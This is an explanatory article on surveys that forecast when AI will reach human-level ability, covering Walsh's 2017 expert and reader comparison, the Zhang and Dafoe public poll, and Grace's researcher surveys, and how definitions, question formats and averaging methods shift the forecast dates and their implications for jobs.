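# Expert and public forecasts of human-level AI, and what they imply for jobs

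## What are people asked when they forecast human-level AI?

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence are estimates of when machines will be able to do the work that people now do. *AI Timeline Surveys*, a list that the research group AI Impacts published in 2015 and updated until 2024, contains twenty surveys that collected such forecasts. The oldest is a 1972 poll of computer scientists.

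In early 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI researchers, robotics researchers and readers of a news article when computers would be able to do most human professions. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reported that the typical expert saw a 50% chance of this by the 2060s and the typical reader by 2039, more than two decades earlier.

In a later survey, the public gave a later date than experts did. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it has run since 2025, when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. But the two surveys were nine years apart, asked about different abilities,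 and included different kinds of experts and members of the public.

### Defining the machine

A *timeline* is a forecast of when machines will reach a stated level of ability. The level is most often called high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, but the term has no fixed meaning. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it in a 2012–2013 survey because they thought "human-level" put some respondents off. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. A machine might meet the second standard well before the first.

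Walsh kept their definition so that he could compare his results with theirs. Other teams wrote their own. Katja Grace of AI Impacts leads the largest series of surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe a 2019 survey whose definition required machines to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The Centre for the Governance of AI used a similar phrase when it surveyed the American public for *High-level machine intelligence*.

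| Survey | How much work | Compared with whom | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom; Walsh | Most human professions | A typical human (match) | None |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers (beat) | Cheaper than people |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task (beat) | None |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Almost all tasks economically relevant today | The median person today (beat) | None |
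| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 (beat) | At most five times the cost of human labour |

The last row defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a looser term for broad human-level ability that some surveys leave undefined. This definition excludes physical work, so a machine could meet it without being able to fix a boiler, though "every task" would include that. It also sets a higher human standard than the definitions that compare machines with a typical or median person.

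Grace and colleagues tell people to ignore tasks in which being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who expects a world war to stall the field must therefore leave the war out of the answer. Some respondents were instead asked about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As a group, respondents gave even odds of machines being able to do every occupation by 2116 and every task by 2047, although the two events sound nearly the same.

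### Three answers and a curve

After defining HLMI, a survey can ask about timing in two ways. A *fixed-probability* question asks for the year by which HLMI is, say, 10%, 50% or 90% likely. A *fixed-year* question asks how likely HLMI is by a given year or within a given number of years. Walsh used fixed-probability questions with eight possible answers, from 2025 to "after 2100" and "never". Müller and Bostrom also used them, but let people pick any year up to 5000. The Centre for the Governance of AI used fixed-year questions, asking 2,000 Americans for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of the two formats and found, as in their earlier surveys, that fixed-year questions produced later dates.

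A hypothetical respondent, Ana, answers a fixed-probability question in 2025 with 2035 for 10%, 2045 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. On a graph with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, a line through these three points is a cumulative probability curve. Its height at any year is the chance she gives that HLMI will have arrived by then. Ana gives a 40% chance that HLMI will arrive between 2035 and 2045, a 40% chance that it will arrive in the thirty years after that, and a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2075 or never. Her *50% date* is 2045. She thinks HLMI is as likely as not to arrive by then, but she is not predicting that it will arrive in that particular year.

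Researchers have to assume a shape for the curve to fill in the years that Ana did not mention. Both the Grace and the Zhang teams use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for how far the curve stretches through time. A computer picks the two numbers that minimize the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the three answers. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually cannot match all three answers exactly. For Ana, the best fit gives roughly 14% by 2035, 46% by 2045 and 94% by 2075, so her fitted 50% date is 2046, a year later than her own answer.

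That is harmless, but some fits are much worse. In the raw data of Grace's 2023 survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found curves that matched two of a person's answers and missed the third. Respondents had typed in numbers and never saw the curves fitted to their answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve also eventually climbs to 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never come. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% of respondents ticked "never" for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question, and the published averages omit them.

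A group's 50% date can be calculated in two ways. The first is to take the median of everyone's 50% dates. Müller and Bostrom's median was 2040, meaning that about half of the respondents named an earlier year and half a later one. (The mean of the same answers was 2081, because nobody can answer earlier than the present and a few people answered centuries later.) The second, used by Grace and colleagues, is to average the probabilities on all the individual curves for each year, which produces an *aggregate forecast*. For example, if Ana's curve is at 46% in 2045 and a more doubtful colleague's is at 4%, their average for that year is 25%. The group's 50% date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which was 2047 in the 2023 survey.

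Researchers disagree widely about such a date, and few of them may hold it. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, the median fixed-probability respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while 15% of respondents said seven years or fewer and another 15% said fifty or more. The probability is also spread over many decades, with the 2023 aggregate passing 20% in 2031 and not reaching 80% until 2110. Because a single date doesn't show this spread, Adamczewski recommends always quoting two points on the curve. His reanalysis, which merges the task and occupation questions, gives 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

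Some forecasts also depend on a condition that people omit when they repeat the date. In 2026, the LEAP panel's median expert forecast for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These forecasts were for the year in which more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that it would. Someone with exactly those views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would put the 50% date between 2050 and 2065.

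### Who counts as an expert, and who as the public

The experts are usually researchers who have published machine-learning papers. For the 2023 survey, the Grace team wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. Grace explains in *FAQ*, a guide to the method, that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would not respond in disproportionate numbers. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when she wrote the guide in late 2025. The respondents build AI systems, but Grace and colleagues caution that skill in AI research is not the same as skill in forecasting.

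Walsh also surveyed 101 roboticists, who had either published at a leading robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and the largest share of their 170 replies, 72, came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The median respondent in that group gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited AI researchers. AI Impacts suggests that attendees might give earlier dates because optimists are more likely to take up a project and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Attendees may also know the most about the problem, so it is hard to correct for their earlier dates.

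Surveys about the economy question other groups of people. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 27 employees of companies that develop or apply advanced AI, and 25 policy researchers. They paid these experts $100 an hour, and the questionnaire took eight hours on average, compared with about 15 minutes for Grace's. They also recruited 38 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, most of whom have no special knowledge of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) counts computer scientists, economists and technologists all as experts. An "expert date" may therefore come from someone who trains neural networks or from someone who studies wages.

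Surveys also differ in whom they count as "the public." Walsh's non-experts were 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for a general audience, who had just read an article about a computer beating top poker players and accepted its invitation to take part. Among the site's readers as a whole, 85% had a university degree and 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more. The 548 chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any country. The Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 2,000 ordinary Americans. Karger and colleagues hired 401 people through an online recruitment platform. LEAP's public group has about 1,400 people, mostly especially engaged participants from earlier research, and the researchers reweight their answers to match the US population. Reweighting can correct for age or income, but people who repeatedly take forecasting surveys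 may still differ from people of the same age and income who never would.

### Ability, adoption and employment

Every definition in the table concerns what machines can do. Grace and colleagues instruct respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, they count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it would choose to.

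Suppose someone expects machines to be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2035, but expects the law to require a person in every cab until 2050. Grace's survey, which includes truck driving, asks for the first date, so their answer should be 2035. The later year is a forecast of *adoption*, when haulage firms use the machines. *Employment* is a separate question, because cheaper freight may lead to more of it, older drivers retire, and some younger ones move into jobs that did not exist before. Walsh lists economic growth, new occupations, globalisation and demographic change among the other factors that affect the number of jobs as work is automated, and he leaves open whether the net effect is a gain or a loss. When he calls an occupation *at risk*, he means that machines may be able to take it over within two decades, which is not a forecast that its workers will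 be unemployed.

Respondents do not always distinguish between whether AI could do a job and whether employers have adopted it. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents took "full automation of labour" to require adoption, although the question's wording did not, and that this may partly explain why the forecast date was so late. The AGI definition in the 2026 LEAP survey is closer to adoption because it requires a system to be on sale, but it allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person, a price at which many employers would have little reason to switch.

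Karger and colleagues asked about AI's capabilities separately from its effects on work. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They told respondents that the scenarios described only capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting new systems into old organisations could delay AI's use. They then asked for an overall forecast of the *labour-force participation rate*, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, and a forecast under each scenario. On average, the economists gave a combined 61% chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios. But in the overall forecasts, the median economist expected participation to fall only slightly by 2030, by about as much as population ageing would explain.

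## How large was the gap when it was first measured?

In January 2017, Walsh set out to check Müller and Bostrom's result. He suspected that their largest group, the people from the conference on artificial general intelligence, expected HLMI early because they had chosen to work on it. That group also had the highest response rate, 64%, compared with 31% for everyone Müller and Bostrom approached. Much AI research dealt with narrow problems like playing Go or reading mammograms, and Walsh guessed that the people working on those problems would make more cautious forecasts.

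Walsh already had a hint that this was so. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had asked fellows of a leading AI society when machines would be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". But Etzioni had asked about a far more capable machine than HLMI and had offered only those four answers, so Walsh could not tell how much the fellows disagreed with Müller and Bostrom's respondents. He decided to put Müller and Bostrom's question to new experts, and to non-experts for comparison.

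### Walsh's nine dates

Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, Walsh collected answers from 200 researchers who had published at two selective AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of *The Conversation*. He kept sending questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied, and he does not report how many people he approached in either field. The response rates are therefore unknown, and readers cannot judge whether the experts who answered resembled those who did not.

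In the first seven of the questionnaire's eight questions, people sorted 70 occupations, ten at a time, into those at risk of automation within two decades and those not at risk. In the eighth, they estimated when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The table gives the median answers beside those that Müller and Bostrom collected in 2012 and 2013.

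| Chance of HLMI | Walsh's AI experts | Walsh's robotics experts | Walsh's non-experts | Müller and Bostrom's experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 | 2075 |

The readers gave earlier dates than both of Walsh's expert groups at every probability level. The gap was seven to nine years at 10%, 22 to 26 years at 50% and about half a century at 90%.

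Müller and Bostrom's column makes it hard to call any of these figures *the* gap. On the same definition, their experts gave a 50% date one year away from that of Walsh's non-experts. Walsh had thought that recent successes in deep learning might have brought experts' dates forward since 2013, but his experts' date was two decades later than that of Müller and Bostrom's experts. The conference delegates' early dates probably explain part of the difference. Yet the most-cited AI researchers in the older survey said 2050, still more than a decade before Walsh's experts. The date given by readers of *The Conversation* was 11 years earlier than that of the most-cited researchers, compared with 22 years earlier than that of Walsh's experts.

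### Reading a year off eight boxes

The 2061 median in Walsh's survey is interpolated. Respondents chose from eight answers: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Walsh calculated the share of people who had chosen each year or an earlier one, then interpolated between the two years on either side of 50%.

As an invented example, suppose 39% of the AI experts had ticked 2050 or earlier for the 50% question, and 64% had ticked 2075 or earlier. The middle expert would then have ticked 2075, and a straight line from 39% in 2050 to 64% in 2075 crosses 50% in 2061. If another 4% of the experts had ticked 2075 instead of an earlier year, the line would start at 35% and cross 50% in about 2063. In a group of 200, eight people changing their answers would move the date by nearly two years, so the four years between the AI and robotics experts mean very little.

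The boxes support a coarser comparison. If a tick at 2075 meant "after 2050 but no later than 2075", each published median gives the interval that the middle person in that group chose, and the gap could be any size those intervals allow.

| Chance of HLMI | Interval of the middle expert (both fields) | Interval of the middle reader | Gap as published | Gap the intervals allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
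| 10% | 2030–2040 | 2025–2030 | 7–9 years | 0–15 years |
| 50% | 2050–2075 | 2030–2040 | 22–26 years | 10–45 years |
| 90% | After 2100 | 2050–2075 | 49–58 years | More than 25 years |

Some people may instead have ticked the year nearest to their own guess. The 50% gap would then be between about 18 and 52 years. The experts' 50% date is later under both readings, but Walsh's description of the gap as "over two decades" depends on the interpolation.

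The experts' 90% dates are the least reliable of the nine. Both fall after 2100, the last specific year respondents could choose, so more than half of each expert group must have ticked "after 2100" or "never". To interpolate these dates, 2109 and 2118, Walsh had to assign a year to "after 2100". He does not say which year he used, and a different one would have changed both dates. He also counted "never" as the last point on the same curve in his charts, whereas Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their averages. Their 2075 and his 2109 are therefore less comparable than they look.

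Walsh ran significance tests on the number of occupations that each group thought were at risk, but he published no tests or margins of error for the dates. He later wrote a book built around the year 2062, which he told Baku magazine was the median date that 300 colleagues had given for machines becoming as smart as humans. The survey had asked them about most human professions, and the median respondent had chosen a 25-year range rather than a single year.

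### What the readers had just read

Walsh wrote the article that led readers to the survey, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished it on its blog. He reported that Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, was about to beat four leading professionals at two-player poker after 120,000 hands. He also listed the games people had already lost to machines, from backgammon in 1979 to Go in 2016, and added reading mammograms, transcribing Chinese and winning dogfights against human pilots to a list that he said "increases almost weekly."

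Walsh then asked whether computers would eventually take all the jobs, cited an Oxford estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk within two decades, and said it was already clear that taxi drivers, truck drivers, radiographers and poker professionals were under threat. He finished by inviting readers to fill in the survey, in return for a donation to a charity of their choice. He also cautioned that Libratus could play against only one opponent and that he expected it to be a few years before a program could handle four or more, and he left open whether technology would create as many jobs as it destroyed. Still, readers reached the survey just after reading a list of machine victories.

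The experts answered the same eight questions, but Walsh does not mention sending them the article. The two groups therefore very probably differed in whether they had just read it, as well as in what they knew about AI. There was no control group of readers who came to the survey from an article about something else, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated.

The respondents also selected themselves. People who read to the end of a story about AI beating poker players and then sorted 70 occupations were probably more interested in automation than the site's average reader, and the site's readers were already highly educated. This may have made the dates they gave earlier or later than the general public's, but we can't tell which from the survey.

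It is also unclear how many readers' answers the 2039 figure is based on. Walsh reports 548 responses, but his table of occupations includes only 473 non-experts. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* notes the mismatch and finds no explanation for it. The date question came last, so people who gave up partway through would not have reached it, and Walsh does not say how many people answered it.

Walsh compared people who published in the field with people who had read his article, and did not measure how much anyone knew about AI. The two groups differ in occupation and country as well as in knowledge, so the comparison does not support the claim in the trade magazine CIO's *Public fear of AI job disruption outstrips expert opinion* (2018) that people's predictions depend on how much they know about AI.

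### A representative sample of Americans

In June 2018 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and her co-author Allan Dafoe surveyed the American public for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. Their sample was much better than Walsh's. According to the Centre's *Appendix A*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 who matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers to correct for remaining differences, including how people had voted in 2016. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis before they saw the data.

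They asked how likely it was that HLMI, meaning machines better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks, would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Their one example of such a task was asking subtle common-sense questions, as travel agents do. The next table shows the answers from all respondents, from the 195 with a degree in computer science or engineering, and from a small pilot the team ran the year before.

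| Years ahead | 2018 median | Middle half of 2018 answers | 2018 median, computing or engineering degree | 2017 pilot median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 30–70% | 50% | 44% |
| 20 | 70% | 50–88% | 70% | 62% |
| 50 | 88% | 70–97% | 73% | 83% |

In 2018, the typical American gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, whereas machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 had given it a 10% chance by 2025. Zhang and Dafoe's aggregate forecast for the public reached 50% in 2026. That was 35 years earlier than the 2061 date that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had obtained from the researchers by the same method in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which Zhang and Dafoe used for comparison. The 2061 date is an aggregate forecast based on a stricter definition, and its agreement with the median of Walsh's AI experts is a coincidence.

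The 54% median for 2028 depends on how Zhang and Dafoe scored the 13% of people who said they did not know. Everyone else's answers fell into seven bands, such as "40–60% chance", and each band was scored by its midpoint, so the median would normally be a midpoint such as 50% or 70%. Zhang and Dafoe gave the people who did not know the average score of everyone who had answered, which works out from the published percentages at 54%, and these identical scores fall in the middle of the ranking. Without them, the median for 2028 is 50%, and the medians for 2038 and 2068 are unchanged. The comparison with the researchers hardly changes, but the median answer for 2028 becomes "as likely as not" rather than "slightly more likely than not".

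The 2026 date also needs care because it is extrapolated from the fitted curves. The earliest year respondents were asked about was 2028. Zhang and Dafoe also left out the survey weights at this step because they could not combine them with their method for estimating uncertainty, so the aggregate forecast does not quite represent the American public.

Individual answers varied widely around these averages. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, 39% of the sample gave HLMI more than a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and 27% gave it less than a 40% chance. When asked about fifty years, the largest group, 41%, gave it more than a 95% chance.

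The 195 public respondents with computing or engineering degrees gave almost the same forecasts as the rest of the public sample for 10 and 20 years ahead. They were noticeably more doubtful that HLMI would arrive within 50 years, giving it a median probability of 73%, compared with 88% for the others. They still expected HLMI far sooner than the researchers did. So technical education alone, at least as measured by a degree, did not explain much of the gap, though the group was small and a civil engineering degree would have qualified someone for it.

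The sample had not read Walsh's article, but in the printed questionnaire the timing question follows a long series of questions about AI. Everyone had just read a short text in which analysts described an AI arms race between the United States and China, with billions of dollars going into it, and had answered a question about whether automation would destroy more jobs than it created. Thinking about powerful AI for half an hour could plausibly make it seem closer, and the survey had no group that got the timing question first.

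### The 2017 pilot

Zhang and Dafoe knew that the researchers' definition of HLMI (every task, better and more cheaply than people) was harder to satisfy than their own, but they did not think this explained the gap. They judged the difference too large to come from definitions. They also wrote that their pilot, which they ran on 13 and 14 July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, had used the researchers' definition and had still produced early dates. Zhang repeated this in the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a podcast episode about the survey.

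The definition they printed for the pilot does not support this. It describes computer systems that "can operate with the intelligence of an average human being" and complete tasks as successfully as an average person. It sets no condition on cost, does not specify that machines must be able to do every task, and requires them only to match people. That is an easier standard than the researchers' and arguably easier than the one in the main survey, so a person could agree with the researchers on everything and still give an earlier date on the pilot question.

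In the pilot, a second American sample also gave high probabilities of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. These are lower than the 2018 figures, which is odd because the machine described was, if anything, less capable. The two groups were recruited differently and a year apart, so there is no way to tell whether the wording had any effect.

In the same interview, Zhang acknowledged that the definitions "might have caused some difference" and said the team planned to ask researchers again. They did so later in 2019, with wording much closer to that of the public survey. The 50% date in the new survey was 2060, which supports her conclusion from the pilot better than the pilot did.

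### What the two surveys add to each other

Walsh asked experts and non-experts the same question, but his non-experts were self-selected and had just read an article about machine victories. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed a representative sample of the public, but compared its answers with those researchers had given to a different question two years earlier.

The two comparisons have different weaknesses. The poker article can't fully explain why lay people gave early dates, because Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had not read it. A difference in definitions can't fully explain it either, because Walsh's groups all had the same one. The article could have caused one gap and the definitions the other, but that would require two unrelated flaws to have produced errors of several decades in the same direction, and the 2019 researcher survey makes it harder to attribute the second gap to definitions.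 The simpler reading is that in 2017 and 2018 lay people in these samples expected human-level AI decades before most researchers who published in the field did.

The question format may also have made the gap look smaller than it was. Zhang and Dafoe used fixed-year questions, which draw later dates from researchers than fixed-probability questions do. If the public responds the same way, a fixed-probability question would have produced a date even earlier than 2026. The researchers' 2061 date averages the two formats, so it includes only part of that delay.

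The surveys together can't establish how large the gap was. Their figures of 22, 26 and 35 years measure different things, because they involve different machines, different experts and different ways of finding the middle of a group's answers. The members of the public surveyed were also mostly American or Australian.

Neither study found out why the groups differed. In the interview, Zhang suggested that the public might picture something else when it hears "AI", or might not understand what research and development involves, and she said the team still had to investigate both ideas. Walsh wrote that technical obstacles might give society more time to adapt than the public feared. He also wrote that someone ought to manage the public's expectations, because funding for AI had collapsed before when progress fell short of what people had been led to expect. His advice assumes that the experts'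 date was better. Comparing two sets of opinions from the same month cannot test this assumption, and in 2018 the forecast years were still far off.

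## How much of the gap comes from wording and arithmetic?

Zhang and Dafoe compared Americans' answers to one question with researchers' answers to another. Walsh asked everyone the same question but had to estimate their dates from eight answer options. Part of each gap could therefore come from the wording of the definition, the way the question asked for a date, or the method used to turn hundreds of answers into a single year. AI researchers have answered many versions of the question, and several surveys assigned the versions at random, so we can roughly estimate the size of these effects.

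### A stricter definition

Walsh's definition of HLMI covered most human professions, and Zhang and Dafoe's covered almost all economically relevant tasks. Grace's covered every task and required machines to do them at a lower cost than human workers. Any machine that meets Grace's definition also meets the other two. But a system that beats most people at accounting, driving and diagnosis and can't rewire an old house might meet Walsh's definition and fail Grace's. So might a system that can do every task but costs three times a human worker's wage.

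A consistent person therefore can't give the strict definition a higher probability than a looser one for any year, and their 50% date for it must be the same or later. Grace and colleagues based the definition in their 2016 survey on Müller and Bostrom's but made it more demanding, so they expected the older surveys to produce earlier dates, other things being equal. This reasoning gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The two dates might be two years apart if machines can do the hardest tasks soon after the rest, or thirty years apart if those tasks take another generation.

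Zhang and Dafoe doubted that definitions explained the gap they found, because the gap was large and because of their 2017 pilot. The pilot's wording was too loose to support this, so only the argument from size remains. To judge that argument, we need to know how much a change of definition shifts the dates people forecast.

Zhang and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of the definition in 2019. The 289 conference authors they surveyed gave a 50% date of 2060 for a looser definition, which covers over 90% of economically relevant tasks. Zhang's team also recalculated the 2016 researchers' date for the strict definition, using the same averaging method, and got 2058, two years earlier. But researchers may have grown more doubtful in the three years between the surveys, which would have hidden the effect of the easier definition.

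In 2019 the team also asked people who had answered the 2016 survey the strict question again. For the 49 whose answers the team could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Another set of researchers in the 2019 survey gave 2060 for the loose definition, which is sixteen years earlier. Four of those years can't be due to the definition, because the 49 had already given a date four years later than the whole 2016 group did on the same question. That leaves about twelve years as an estimate of the definition's effect, but it is a weak one, since the group was small and its move from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant.

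Comparing Grace's researchers with Walsh's experts gives a smaller effect. The median researcher in the 2016 survey gave 2057 for the strictest definition, and Walsh's median AI expert gave 2061 for the loosest. Grace and colleagues called the two questions almost identical and took the agreement as a sign that experts outside machine learning shared their respondents' views. Yet Walsh had borrowed Müller and Bostrom's wording, which Grace and colleagues describe in an appendix as less demanding. Either the difference in strictness barely affected people's answers, or Walsh's experts were more cautious and the two differences cancelled out. Müller and Bostrom got 2040 from their own experts with the same wording, so the choice of experts can matter more than the choice of definition.

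### Every task and every occupation

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect, though the change in wording looks trivial. In each of Grace's surveys, respondents were randomly assigned to forecast either HLMI, which is about every *task*, or full automation of labour, which is about every *occupation*.

Grace's team has run the survey four times. It received 352 responses in 2016, from authors at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 in 2022. The 2023 survey, the first to draw on six publication venues, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The team ran the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580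 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Responses | 50% date, every task (HLMI) | 50% date, every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The sources differ by a year or two on some of these. Grace and colleagues first reported 122 years for every occupation in the 2016 survey, which would be 2138, and Portfolio has 2059 for the 2022 HLMI date.)

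The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The questions were nearly the same each time, and respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two. The 13-year shift is therefore probably a real change of opinion, in the year after ChatGPT came out. According to its team, the 2024 survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it takes its names.

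The difference between tasks and occupations is harder to explain. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, or very nearly. If anything, occupations should be automated first. In 2023, 1,714 people were randomly assigned the question about tasks and 774 the question about occupations, so the 69-year gap can't come from a difference between the two groups. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for it. According to Portfolio, they still couldn't explain it after the 2024 results.

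They do point out two differences between the questions. Only the people who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And the people who forecast occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated and dated that too. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace, say, midwives until 2150 can hardly say that they will replace everyone by 2060. The people who forecast tasks were not asked to think of the hardest case first.

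Some people may also have taken full automation to require adoption, as Grace's team suspects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A researcher spending 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire could easily misread it the same way.

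Grace and colleagues also estimated the date by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolating. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years people gave for every task than to the 93 years for every occupation. The method is crude because it ignores any acceleration and treats one area at a time, but its result supports the earlier date.

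The earlier date is also the one that people repeat. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He argues for merging the two sets of answers with equal weight, which gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2073. This avoids choosing one set over the other, but neither group of respondents gave that year.

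Zhang and Dafoe's argument that a 35-year gap is too large for wording to explain looks weak beside the 2016 survey, which they both co-wrote. In that survey, AI researchers' 50% date was 45 years away for every task and 122 years away for every occupation. The two wordings describe what is logically almost the same event, yet the answers differed by 77 years, so wording could explain a gap of 35 years.

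### Naming a year or naming a probability

The format of the question also matters. Fixed-probability questions ask for a year and fixed-year questions ask for a probability, but both should produce the same forecast curve. In Grace's 2023 survey, the half of respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the half who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, when naming years made researchers' timelines 57% shorter.

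This happens with narrower questions too. When Grace's respondents forecast the automation of retail sales work, the median person in the half who gave probabilities thought there was a 50% chance of it by 2043. In the half who named years, about 85% gave an earlier date for a 50% chance.

The effects of the question format and of the choice between tasks and occupations combine. Adamczewski's table of the raw answers includes the median chance that respondents gave to machines matching people within 20 years (by 2043).

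| What people forecast | People who named years | People who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% | 30% |
| Every occupation | Under 10% | 2% |

All four groups came from the same pool of AI researchers in the same month. They thought human-level machines by 2043 were either as likely as not or close to impossible, depending on which version they got. Adamczewski notes that a purist might say expert opinion on this is unstable or undefined, rather than that experts disagree. That seems a fair description, at least of opinion about any single date.

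Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that earlier forecasting studies had documented the difference between the two formats but gave no clear guidance on which leads to better predictions, so they averaged the results. The published dates of 2061, 2060 and 2047 are all such averages.

### Turning many curves into one date

These published dates also depend on how researchers combine individual forecasts. Grace's team averages everyone's fitted curves and takes the year when the average crosses 50%, which can differ noticeably from the median of people's own dates.

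An example with three invented researchers shows what the averaging does. Bo's 50% date is 10 years away, Cem's is 15 and Dina's is 200. To keep the sums short, suppose that each of them has an exponential curve, a simpler relative of the gamma curve that needs only one number:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

F(t) is the chance that HLMI arrives within t years, and m is the person's 50% date. For Bo, the chance that HLMI has *not* arrived is a half after 10 years, a quarter after 20 years and an eighth after 30.

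| Years from now | Bo (m = 10) | Cem (m = 15) | Dina (m = 200) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 37% | 3% | 30% |
| 15 | 65% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 22 | 78% | 64% | 7% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 90% | 16% | 68% |
| 148 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

The median of the three dates is Cem's 15 years. The mean is 75 years, which is not close to any of them. The averaged curve reaches 50% at about 22 years, seven years after the median. Dina's probability is still near zero then, so the other two must average about 75% to bring the overall average to 50%.

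The averaged date depends much more on how many people share Dina's doubts than on how strong those doubts are. If her 50% date were 2,000 years away instead of 200, the averaged curve would cross 50% at about 24 years, but adding one more person with her original view would move the date to about 38 years. An averaged date therefore partly measures the share of sceptics in a group, and a group with a larger share of sceptics will get a later date even if its typical member has the same view as another group's.

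The effect is far larger at higher probabilities. Cem's own curve reaches 80% after 35 years, but the averaged curve takes 148, because Bo and Cem are soon certain and any further rise depends on Dina. In the 2023 data, Adamczewski found that the averaged curve for every occupation reached 80% in 2843. He also found that researchers were split about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster gave a probability near zero and another gave one near 100%, so the average fell in the middle, where there were few answers.

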